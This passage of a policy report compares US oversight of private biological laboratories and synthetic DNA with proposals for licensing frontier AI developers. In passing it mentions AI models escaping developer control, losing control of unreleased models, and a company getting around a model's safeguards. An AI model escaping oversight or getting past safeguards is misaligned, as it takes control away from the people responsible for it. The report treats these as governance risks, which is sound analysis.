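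The police arrested Ori Solomon, an Israeli citizen who they believed managed the property. Federal prosecutors charged him with having guns, which his immigration status prohibited, and the authorities accused him of improperly disposing of hazardous waste. Investigators said that several people who had been in the house became ill, but did not publicly establish a cause. Capozzi said his client was not involved in any laboratory there. Zhu had been in custody since October 2023, so he could not have worked in the garage himself.

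Almost a month after the search, the FBI had not announced what was in the samples. The resemblance between the two collections of bottles and refrigerators is a good reason to test them, but it does not show that either contained anything dangerous.

### What prosecutors proved

In October 2023 federal prosecutors charged Zhu with making and distributing misbranded medical devices and lying to the FDA. They later added charges of wire fraud and conspiracy. Prosecutors alleged that Zhu and his partner, Zhaoyan Wang, imported hundreds of thousands of COVID-19 tests from a Chinese company the couple controlled, disguised them as pregnancy tests, which the couple were allowed to import, and told customers that the tests were American-made. Prosecutors put the couple's proceeds at about $1.7 million. Wang flew to China days after the warehouse search. Prosecutors charged her in August 2024, and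 she had not returned by early 2026.

After a two-week trial in May 2026, a jury found Zhu guilty of conspiracy, selling more than a million false tests and lying to the FDA, according to ABC30's *Reedley biolab case remains unresolved as Zhu sentencing is delayed* (2026). He was convicted on 12 counts and could face close to 30 years in prison. In late October his lawyers asked for a new trial, and the court scheduled that motion for November 16 and the sentencing for December 14, according to KMJ's *Delay in Sentencing for Man Convicted of Running Illegal Biolab in Reedley* (2026).

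The headline on the KMJ story, like many others, is misleading, because no count concerned the vials, the mice or the laboratory itself. Prosecutors never charged Zhu with possessing a select agent or with having a biological agent for a non-peaceful purpose, and either charge would have been hard to prove without tested samples. Nobody has proved that the warehouse contained Ebola virus, that Zhu intended to harm anyone with the microbes, that he worked for the Chinese government or that he ran a laboratory in Las Vegas.

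Prosecutors also had to rely on fraud law in Larry Wayne Harris's case. The 2002 Act would now cover his plague bacteria, but a company that keeps unlisted pathogens in household refrigerators may still be breaking only the laws on sales, the treatment of workers and waste disposal.

### Fresno County's ordinance

In January 2024 Fresno County's Board of Supervisors approved an ordinance that requires yearly inspections of private biological laboratories and gives county health officials more power to enter them. Cities have to sign on before the ordinance applies to them, and by February 2026 only five of the county's 15 cities had done so. Nathan Magsig, a county supervisor, said the result was "almost a patchwork" and called for federal regulation.

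The ordinance applies to private laboratories whether or not they take federal money, and it does not depend on a list of agents. It would make known laboratories easier to inspect. In Reedley, the county spent months getting permission to enter the warehouse. The ordinance would do less to help officials find hidden laboratories. Harper found the Reedley warehouse because of a hose, and the Las Vegas police acted on a tip. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* argues that the country relies too much on such chance discoveries. It also notes that border agents can seize suspicious biological material but have no standard procedure for identifying it.

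### The May 2025 order and NIH's draft policy

On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. Most of it concerns federally funded research, but one section gave the White House science office 180 days to develop a strategy to govern, limit and track dangerous gain-of-function research done without federal money. Gain-of-function research changes an organism so that it has a new or stronger ability, such as spreading more easily. The strategy was also supposed to extend the screening of DNA orders to privately funded buyers. If existing law did not give the government enough power, officials were to propose legislation.

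The last instruction reflected a limit on presidential power. A president can attach conditions to grants but usually needs an act of Congress to impose new duties on a private company. The main policies that followed the order rely on conditions attached to federal money.

On July 28, 2026, the White House published a policy prohibiting seven categories of research, according to *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), an essay for the advocacy group Biosafety Now. The banned work includes adapting bird flu to infect people, recreating the 1918 influenza virus and making "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. The policy assigns duties to scientists, research institutions and federal agencies. But it is not a statute, and it is enforced mainly through the threat of lost funding, so a company that has never had a grant has little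 to lose under it.

On August 19, 2026, NIH proposed extending its safety guidelines beyond genetic engineering to all research that involves disease-causing microbes, toxins or modified cells and could endanger human health (NIH, *Request for Comment*, 2026). The draft policy would also divide oversight among the government, the institution and the individual scientist according to risk, and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

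The draft would apply to every such project at an institution that receives any NIH funding, including projects that private donors pay for. A biotechnology company with one small NIH grant would have to follow it in all its laboratories, while a competitor funded entirely by investors would not. NIH asked commenters how to encourage voluntary compliance at institutions it does not fund, which shows it did not think it could compel them. Comments closed on October 19, and the policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

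### Ordering synthetic DNA

A scientist can order pieces of DNA from a supplier and assemble them into genes or even a whole virus. A private laboratory must register before making a listed virus this way, but that rule does little good if nobody knows that the laboratory has ordered the pieces.

HHS first issued guidance on screening gene synthesis orders in 2010, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. In 2024 the Biden administration required scientists with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that screened orders and customers, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The administration relied on suppliers to attest that they did this screening.

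The White House replaced that framework on November 5, 2026, 15 months after the deadline in Trump's order. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the new rules, which take full effect in October 2027. People with federal life sciences funding may buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years.

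The policy also covers new benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. They must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions NIST has checked. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, and one scientist's violation can count against a whole university.

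Several biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but criticized its reach, as 王 (2026) reported in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*. Kevin Esvelt of MIT said that someone could avoid the 50-nucleotide threshold by dividing an order among suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or replace older synthesizers, and that scientists can alter organisms without ordering new DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would have enough money to do the work in time.

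The policy does not bind buyers who take no federal money. Suppliers that serve both kinds of customers may screen everyone because running two systems is inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. The policy is therefore weaker than the select agent rules, which apply regardless of who funds the work.

Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, could close the gap by regulating the suppliers. The House bill dates from August 31, 2026, and was still in the Energy and Commerce Committee according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to combine the bills into one that covers every supplier and requires the Commerce Department to write binding rules. Both bills will lapse unless Congress passes them before its session ends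 in January 2027.

Support for mandatory screening is unusually broad. Scientists, technologists and former White House officials called for it in June, according to GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), and major American suppliers have endorsed legislation. AEI argues that a law would mostly require what responsible companies already do. The law could still be a good idea if it burdened established companies' cheaper rivals, but its details need examining because the established companies would benefit. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Hopkins (2026) lists gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over its regulator, among the risks. She also suggests that American requirements could spread abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to meet them to sell in the United States.

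### Used equipment from federal laboratories

From 2022 through 2025, HHS and the Agriculture Department sold 1,316 pieces of surplus laboratory equipment to buyers in the United States and Canada, some of them apparently resellers, according to a GAO review described in CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’*. Nine of the pieces were freeze dryers or mass spectrometers subject to export controls. Federal regulations require departments to tell the agency that handles the sales about such controls, but these two had not.

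GAO's investigators also used false identities, including an invented nonprofit, to acquire four pieces of laboratory equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. The departments that control access to anthrax had concentrated on decontaminating equipment before selling it and had not assessed who might buy it.

The departments generally agreed with GAO's recommendations to identify controlled equipment before sale and regularly assess the risk that buyers might misuse it. These changes would affect federal sellers, not private laboratories. Universities and companies also sell used equipment, most of which has ordinary uses, so tighter controls on federal sales would make it only slightly harder for a suspicious buyer to obtain equipment.

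The next table shows how each measure would affect a private laboratory that takes no federal money.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Does it bind such a laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| Select agent rules | In force | Yes, if it holds a listed agent above any exempt amount |
| PATRIOT Act ban on possession without a peaceful purpose | In force | Yes, for any biological agent |
| Fresno County ordinance | Approved January 2024 | Yes, where it applies |
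| High-risk research policy | Issued July 2026 | Not in practice |
| NIH biosafety policy | Draft | No |
| DNA screening policy | Full effect in October 2027 | No |
| S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 | Pending in Congress | They are aimed at its DNA suppliers |
| GAO's equipment recommendations | Departments generally agree | No |

### A license for every high-containment laboratory

Congress could require a federal license for every BSL-3 and BSL-4 laboratory, whatever organisms it handles and whoever funds it. The government would then at least know where these laboratories are, since the program's count leaves out those that work only with unlisted agents. GAO reported in 2013 that there were no national standards for designing, building or operating high-containment laboratories. GAO and the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity have recommended extending federal oversight to privately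 funded research in some circumstances.

Supporters can also argue that a license based on containment would depend less on a list. Critics of the present system say that a list "assumes that we already know what to worry about". A company that builds a BSL-3 laboratory to study a newly discovered virus would need a license from the start, even if HHS took years to decide whether to list it.

But this kind of license would have missed the Reedley warehouse, which was not a high-containment laboratory. It would cover businesses with proper airflow and filters but not anyone who kept the same microbes without them. Because institutions choose their own biosafety levels, some might also classify their work at BSL-2 to avoid needing a license.

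A license based on the organism would avoid that problem, but Congress would have to decide how dangerous an organism must be to require one. A threshold that included herpes or hepatitis viruses could cover thousands of hospitals, clinics and teaching laboratories. One compromise would be to require a short notification for moderately dangerous organisms and a full license for those that cause serious disease. A notification would be a small burden and would give inspectors somewhere to start, though a business that is hiding from regulators would not send one. The requirement would still help in that case, mainly because officials who found an undeclared laboratory could act at once without first proving what was in the vials.

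Opponents of wider requirements say the existing rules protect adequately at a reasonable cost. They warn that these requirements could put American companies at a disadvantage and push research to countries with looser rules. Cost is a serious concern, since the expense of the present rules has already led some laboratories to give up select agents. A laboratory can avoid the present rules by switching to an unlisted organism, but it could not avoid a universal license that way. The warning about research moving abroad applies less to countries such as Germany that already license this work.

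### A single biosafety agency

Others want to change the regulator. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2022 call by Ryan Ritterson and colleagues for a national agency for biorisk management. It also describes an option for Congress to combine the select agent rules, the biosafety manual and the policies on risky research into one framework. A separate agency would not fund research or run laboratories, so it would avoid the conflicts of interest that GAO criticized at CDC and APHIS. A single framework would give laboratories one set of instructions, which might satisfy critics who complain that the present policies overlap.

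Making the regulator an independent agency would not by itself extend the rules to private laboratories. The Risky Research Review Act, a 2024 Senate bill, would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board with the power to block high-risk projects, but the board would have reviewed only work seeking federal money or done at federal agencies. A new agency would need a law giving it authority over private work.

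A single agency might also lose expertise. APHIS's inspectors know livestock and crop diseases, and CDC's know human ones. Both groups would have to move to the new agency, or it would have to replace them. During the transition, laboratories could face delays like those that followed the 2002 Act. Congress could reduce this risk by first extending the existing program to a wider range of private laboratories and moving it to an independent agency later.

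## Proposals and legal authority for licensing AI developers

A licensing requirement for AI developers would forbid an activity, such as training or releasing a very capable model, until a government body approved it. The select agent program requires a laboratory to get approval before it keeps anthrax, but no American law requires similar approval for AI companies. Most of the bills that members of Congress were promoting in late 2026 would let a company proceed unless an official intervened. This is a weaker arrangement, although news reports often describe both as a power to "block" models.

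### What a license could attach to

A frontier AI developer assembles or rents a large cluster of specialized chips, trains a model on it, and releases the model to users. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, considered requiring a license at each stage. Microsoft, for example, might need one for its data centers, and OpenAI might need one to train a model there and another to release it.

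Licensing only a model's release would be simpler, but it would not cover earlier risks. A thief could copy a model from an insecure data center during training, and a model can do damage during testing. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

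Licensing was among the first ideas for governing frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and suggested licensing as one way to enforce compliance. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed a license for advanced models the same year. In 2024 Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King published a framework that would have required a license before release, but Congress enacted none of these proposals.

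A licensing law must also define which models it covers. Lawmakers have usually based the definition on the amount of computing used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. California's legislature set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that thresholds based on a count of training operations are already failing. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below California's threshold, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and coding. Models of this kind also do better with more computing time to work on a question, and the count doesn't include that time. A developer can also keep a training run just under the limit.

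Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that if regulation depended on testing models for danger, a company would have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities in its own models. They would instead regulate companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The companies' duties could cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee who sabotages safety systems or a rival government that steals a training method. Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether those duties should include a license.

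A spending threshold also leaves a gap, because it would exempt a small firm that trained a dangerous model cheaply or obtained a copy of one. The select agent program avoids this gap by covering companies of any size.

### Why the 2002 Act probably does not reach AI

Officials could license AI without new legislation if an existing law already gave them the power. The Institute for Law and AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, written while President Biden's 2023 AI order was in force, examined 11 groups of laws in order of likely usefulness, with the select agent program last.

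The argument for using the 2002 Act starts from a clause that requires HHS to establish "safeguard and security measures to prevent access" to select agents for terrorism or other crimes. A sufficiently capable model might help a terrorist make a select agent, so controlling who can build or release such models would be a measure to prevent access. A journal article that the Institute cites uses similar reasoning to argue that HHS could use the clause to make DNA suppliers screen their orders.

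Applying the clause to AI requires a much broader reading than applying it to DNA. A DNA supplier may ship a physical part of a listed virus, while a model provides knowledge that someone might use to make one. The clause also appears under a heading about transfers of listed agents, and HHS has used it only to regulate those transfers. According to the Institute, HHS seems to interpret its authority too narrowly to regulate AI, and it lacks the resources and expertise to regulate frontier models generally. At most, it might manage a scheme for models designed for tasks such as drug discovery and gene editing.

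The Institute expects that if HHS tried anyway, courts would probably find that it had acted *ultra vires*, or beyond the power Congress gave it. A favorable ruling would let HHS act against models that make it easier to obtain select agents, but not against a model whose main danger was hacking, which was the concern behind the government's interventions in 2026.

The Institute also considered the federal ban on biological weapons. The government could argue that a company that releases a model useful for making such weapons is "knowingly" assisting their development, and ask a court to stop it. Nobody has brought such a case, and a company that releases a general-purpose model could answer that it had no particular weapon-maker in mind.

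Other laws looked more promising. The president could attach safety conditions to federal contracts, though a company could avoid them by giving up federal money, as private laboratories can with the DNA screening rules. Under export controls, the Commerce Department can treat showing controlled software to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. It can also impose a license requirement on a company by letter, without first writing a rule, as it did with the chipmaker Nvidia in 2022. Even so, the Institute concluded that a comprehensive licensing system would need new legislation.

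### Whether model weights are speech

Even a new law could conflict with the First Amendment. Requiring a license before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts view with particular suspicion. Courts have held that source code can be protected expression, and in the 1990s they struck down export rules that stopped people from publishing encryption software.

It is unclear how far those rulings apply to a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The Institute for Law and AI thinks the government has a stronger case for restricting weights than for restricting other software, because weights only tell a computer what to do and no human can read them. But it also says that how the First Amendment applies to controls on software is very uncertain.

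The First Amendment risk depends on what the license covers. A ban on posting weights online without approval comes closest to a ban on publishing, while a duty to secure a data center or admit inspectors mostly regulates conduct. Export rules avoid most of the problem because they generally exempt anything already available to the public, and the government can control private software much as it controls physical goods. Because of this exemption, however, export rules generally cannot stop a company from giving its model away to everyone.

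Possession of anthrax raised no such question, because a vial of bacteria is not a form of expression and the 2002 Act does not restrict what people may write about the bacteria they are barred from holding. The nearest equivalent to a file of model weights is probably a virus's genome sequence, since both are information that someone with the right equipment can turn into something dangerous. The program regulates genetic material that can produce the live virus, but not the written sequence.

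The Atomic Energy Act is an American precedent for controlling dangerous information. It bars people from disclosing nuclear weapons design data if they have reason to believe that someone will use it to injure the United States. However, the Institute notes that this law might itself be open to a First Amendment challenge, so it is a weak basis for licensing AI.

### The June order and the export controls

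On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release, according to De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Participation was to be voluntary. Under the order, this part could not be read as authorizing any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

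Ten days later, the Commerce Department placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the public lost access to both. *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way, reports that another company had found a way around Fable's safeguards and alerted officials. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. The administration did not explain what had changed.

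On June 26 OpenAI gave only a small group of partners access to GPT-5.6, saying that the government had asked it to start with a limited release. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, calls this de facto licensing. The term fairly describes the pressure on companies, since OpenAI waited for approval before its full release. But companies had no published conditions to meet and no defined way to appeal. De Mooy adds that about 100 organizations received early access under unpublished criteria, and in August the White House said it would keep the framework secret. The select agent program sets few deadlines for its own decisions, but applicants can read its rules and appeal a refusal.

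In September, Trump signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia. According to the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the accord relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and outside auditors assess safety, but leaves room for later regulation. It does not require anyone to seek approval for a model.

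### Vetting before release, or power to intervene

Sexton's August 2026 memo comes closest to proposing a true license. Every frontier model would have to pass a review before release. The reviewer could be the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that now tests models voluntarily submitted to it. Sexton argues that the job would require raising CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year.

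Alternatively, the government could license private auditors to do the reviews. Sexton sees drawbacks in both options. A government agency may take years to make decisions, while companies release new models every few months, and a president could misuse the agency's power. Private auditors might move faster, but the companies they audit would pay them, and they would have more trouble getting classified information.

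The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July, also uses private auditors but gives them a different job. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. The bill would license the auditors but not the developers, and Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide beforehand whether a model was safe enough to release.

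Anthropic has circulated a narrower draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion in losses or killing or badly hurting at least 51 people. The harm would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and it would need an order from a federal judge.

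A judge's involvement would make political misuse harder, which Anthropic has reason to want after June. But if officials must wait until a catastrophe is near, they may act too late. Anthropic would also be subject to the standard it drafted. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*.

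Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on November 30, proposing mandatory risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, and government authority to block models that fail independent safety tests. He also suggested that companies might wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. If a company had to pass the tests before releasing a model, this would effectively be a license.

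The next table also includes two bills described in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

| Proposal | Would a company need approval first? | Who could stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Sexton's vetting plan | Yes, before each release | CAISI or a licensed private auditor |
| FRONTIER Act | No | The Secretary of Commerce, for an imminent catastrophic risk |
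| AI Kill Switch Act | No | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after certain catastrophic incidents |
| Anthropic's draft | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No one could proceed during the initial pause | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence |

The last of these is the strictest. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would bar companies from training any system using more than 10²⁵ operations until the new department was fully staffed and had written safety rules. People who recklessly broke certain provisions could face up to 20 years in prison, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. In 2003, by contrast, HHS let laboratories that already held select agents keep working while they applied.

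### The case against licensing

Opponents argue that American companies are in a race, above all with China, and would lose their lead if they had to wait for permission. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Trump has gone further and dismissed the danger as a "hoax". The argument about competition doesn't depend on that claim, since someone can think the risks are real and still believe they would be worse if a less careful country led.

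Opponents also doubt that the government is competent to license AI developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who don't oppose all regulation, stress that the government has little technical expertise and warn that broad rules would spread it thinner while burdening startups. Ball joined the White House science office after co-writing their paper. Even Smith, who supports considering licenses, concedes that badly designed ones could entrench a handful of powerful companies. Requiring licenses only above a high spending threshold would spare startups but wouldn't fix the shortage of expertise.

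The select agent program gives some support to the fear of delay, since one applicant approved in 2024 had been waiting since 2019. To limit delay, De Mooy proposes a fixed deadline for review, after which a company could release its model unless the government invoked a specific legal power to stop it. This would protect companies from a slow regulator, but an overworked regulator might let a dangerous model through because it ran out of time to review it.

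Political abuse is a more serious concern. The Center for American Progress, which wants Congress to act, imagines an administration that secretly demands changes to what a model will say as a condition of release, or favors a company in which the president's family has invested. Sexton notes that the government treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently from Fable 5, though he considers their capabilities similar. These are good reasons to insist on published standards and access to the courts, but weaker reasons to reject licensing, because the government imposed the June controls without any licensing law.

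### State laws and the next Congress

States have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will require large developers to register with the state when it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither law requires a company to get approval before training or releasing a model. Some states also have rules on outside evaluation, which Anthropic's draft would partly override.

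The people writing the bills disagree about whether federal law should replace state laws. A June draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Senate negotiators combined a similar override with a legal duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The Senate talks had stalled by September 29, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

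More recent proposals leave states more room to regulate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and may go ahead without Obernolte. On November 19, two Democrats and a Republican released an outline of a SAFE AI Act that would let states adopt stronger protections. The outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, but the announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), does not mention a license.

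Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. They would still need four Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, and many more in both chambers to override a veto by Trump. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, has said he hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk (WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*). An emergency power to stop a dangerous model seems more likely to attract those votes than a license, since several of the bills already contain such a power and Trump has ruled out mandatory licensing in his order.

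## Which parts of the program would carry over to AI developers

A law that licensed AI developers would need many of the same parts as the select agent program, including a definition of what it covers and a procedure for reporting accidents. Some parts would need only small changes. Others work because inspectors can open the freezers where dangerous microbes are kept, and those parts would fail if Congress applied them unchanged to computer files.

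### Earlier comparisons

Markus Anderljung and colleagues cited the program in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) as a rare example of government approval at the research stage. Most licensing starts later, when a company wants to sell a product. They argued that earlier approval might suit frontier models, partly because companies often use new models internally before releasing them. They wanted to reserve licensing for the riskiest work and to use it only if weaker rules proved inadequate.

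The most detailed comparison is Anderson-Samways and Acharya's *Catching bugs* (2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They interviewed three former CDC officials, who all thought that registration worked. They also noted that the program suspended or revoked about 10 registrations from 2003 to 2016, and that it had about 300 registered entities in 2016. They concluded that the program was a good precedent for licensing AI research, but that its fixed list dealt poorly with new dangers.

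The suspensions show that inspectors found serious violations and acted on them, but not how many accidents or thefts the program prevented. Two of the three officials had been inspectors in the program, so they were partly judging their own work.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) would copy only the program's national database. Developers would have to report each frontier model before releasing it, including its size, the computing used to train it and the results of safety tests. They would confirm or update the entry twice a year, and the government could fine them a percentage of their turnover for not complying. The paper recommends against a licensing requirement. A registry would be cheap and quick to set up, and the government also started with notifications from laboratories in 2002. But officials who learned from the registry that a model was dangerous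 would need some other power to stop its release.

None of these works compares inventories, personnel checks or incident reports in detail, or applies the program's timetable to an AI law, so those comparisons are original to this report.

### Safety levels borrowed from biology

The best-known borrowing from biology came from a company, Anthropic, whose first safety policy (2023) introduced AI safety levels (ASL) modeled loosely on biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that obviously posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess. ASL-2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed some ability to act on their own. Each level required stricter security and testing than the one below, and Anthropic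 promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle.

Anthropic pointed out at the time that the analogy was weak in one respect, because BSL-4 was designed around existing viruses while the higher AI levels described systems that nobody had built. Vaniver made the same point in the LessWrong post *Vaniver's thoughts on Anthropic's RSP*. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training an ASL-3 model.

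In 2024 Anthropic redefined its AI Safety Levels as sets of safeguards instead of types of model, which is closer to how biologists use biosafety levels. In 2025 it stopped promising to define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities did not arrive in neat groups. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the levels only to describe present safeguards. For future models, the company found a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and now prefers to ask how a developer would have to argue that its systems are safe.

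The change allows for safeguards that nobody has invented yet, but it makes compliance harder to judge. An inspector can check whether a BSL-3 laboratory has inward airflow, but it is a matter of opinion whether a safety argument is strong enough, and Anthropic acknowledges that companies may disagree.

Anthropic borrowed from the biosafety manual, which is mostly guidance, rather than the select agent rules, which carry penalties. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* called for ways to hold developers accountable if they classify a dangerous model as safe. But according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies adopted similar voluntary frameworks, and these provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

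The manual also contains short statements about particular microbes, with advice on handling each one. *Biosafety Regulations (BMBL) and their relevance for AI*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, suggests publishing similar summaries of individual AI models. Customers might find these useful, but a licensing program would still need a rule for models that nobody has studied.

### Thresholds instead of a list

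The select agent list works because most of the organisms on it existed long before the government wrote it. Customers could be using a new frontier model before officials added it to a list, so an AI law would have to describe the models it covers in advance, as HHS did when it listed chimeric coronaviruses that nobody had made yet.

A threshold based on computing power is easy to apply because a company knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before starting it. But computing power is a poor guide to danger, as o1-mini showed. A threshold based on a model's capabilities would match the danger better, but a company can test for them only after training at least part of the model.

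Capabilities are also hard to define. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon. Another covers models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic revised the second threshold in April and July 2026 and said it had "proven difficult to operationalize". A company can rewrite its own policy in a few weeks, but a regulator would have to defend a vague definition in court.

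Anderson-Samways and Acharya compare this problem with the National Research Council's finding that scientists could not reliably predict a microbe's behavior from its genome. They suggest adapting the council's "yellow flag" idea, so that a planned model would get a closer look if it were unusually large or trained on an unusual kind of data.

A workable law could use computing or spending to determine which companies had to notify the regulator and submit to tests, and use the test results to determine which models needed a license. This resembles the Canadian system that Anderson-Samways and Acharya recommend. Canada lists known pathogens but also requires laboratories to assess the risks of new ones, whoever pays for the work.

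The program's exclusions would also be useful. A company could ask the regulator to exempt a large model that had no dangerous abilities. As with excluded strains, the exemption would have to end if someone made the model more dangerous, because further training can cheaply add abilities to a finished model. Anthropic's original definition of ASL-3 covered models that could become dangerous through extra work costing less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

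### Possession and inventory

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that some risks "arise from merely possessing a powerful AI model", because someone could steal it or it could escape during internal use. The Select Agent Program regulates possession of anthrax for the same reason, and that reason supports requiring a license for companies that hold the weights of dangerous models.

Counting copies of a model would achieve little, because a thief can copy the file and leave the original in place. Inventories can miss stolen bacteria too, but a thief needs skill and equipment to grow a useful quantity from a trace, while a copied model works immediately on suitable computers. The company also cannot recover a stolen model, because the thief can keep making copies.

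Records of access to model weights would be a better counterpart to an inventory. In 2024 Anthropic described plans to require more than one person's approval for access to weights, make that access temporary and monitor it (Anthropic 2026). It also planned to use decoys, including fake weights, to detect intruders. A regulator could require these controls and inspect the access records.

The program's approval of each shipment would be harder to apply to AI developers. The program approved 231 transfers in 2024, but a developer might copy a model to many computers in a day. A license could instead name the data centers where a company may keep the weights, as a certificate names the rooms where a laboratory may keep its agents. The company would need separate approval only to send the weights to another location or company.

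The possession rule would not work once a company published a model's weights, because anyone could then possess them. The regulator would have to decide before release whether to allow publication, which raises the First Amendment problems that export controls mostly avoid.

Most users of an AI model never possess it. They send questions to a computer that the developer controls, and a person who gets past the safeguards can do harm without stealing the model. Laboratories don't give the public remote access to their pathogens, so the program offers little guidance on this risk. Rules for releasing a model would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from drug approval, which *Frontier AI Regulation* uses as its analogy for licensing deployment.

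### Restricted training runs

The rule on restricted experiments is more promising, because it covers a few named activities and leaves other research to the ordinary registration process. Anderson-Samways and Acharya report that CDC received 113 requests about possible restricted experiments from 2014 to 2021. Only 20 met the definition, and CDC denied eight of those because the experiments could have made a disease harder to control. These figures suggest that laboratories ask when they are unsure and that approval is not automatic.

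An AI regulator could similarly require approval for training that deliberately teaches a model to design pathogens or break into computers. But general training can also produce dangerous abilities that the developer did not intend, and a rule based on the purpose of the training would not cover it. A scientist who gives plague bacteria resistance to an antibiotic usually knows what the experiment is meant to do, while a company that trains a larger general-purpose model may not know what the model can do until afterward.

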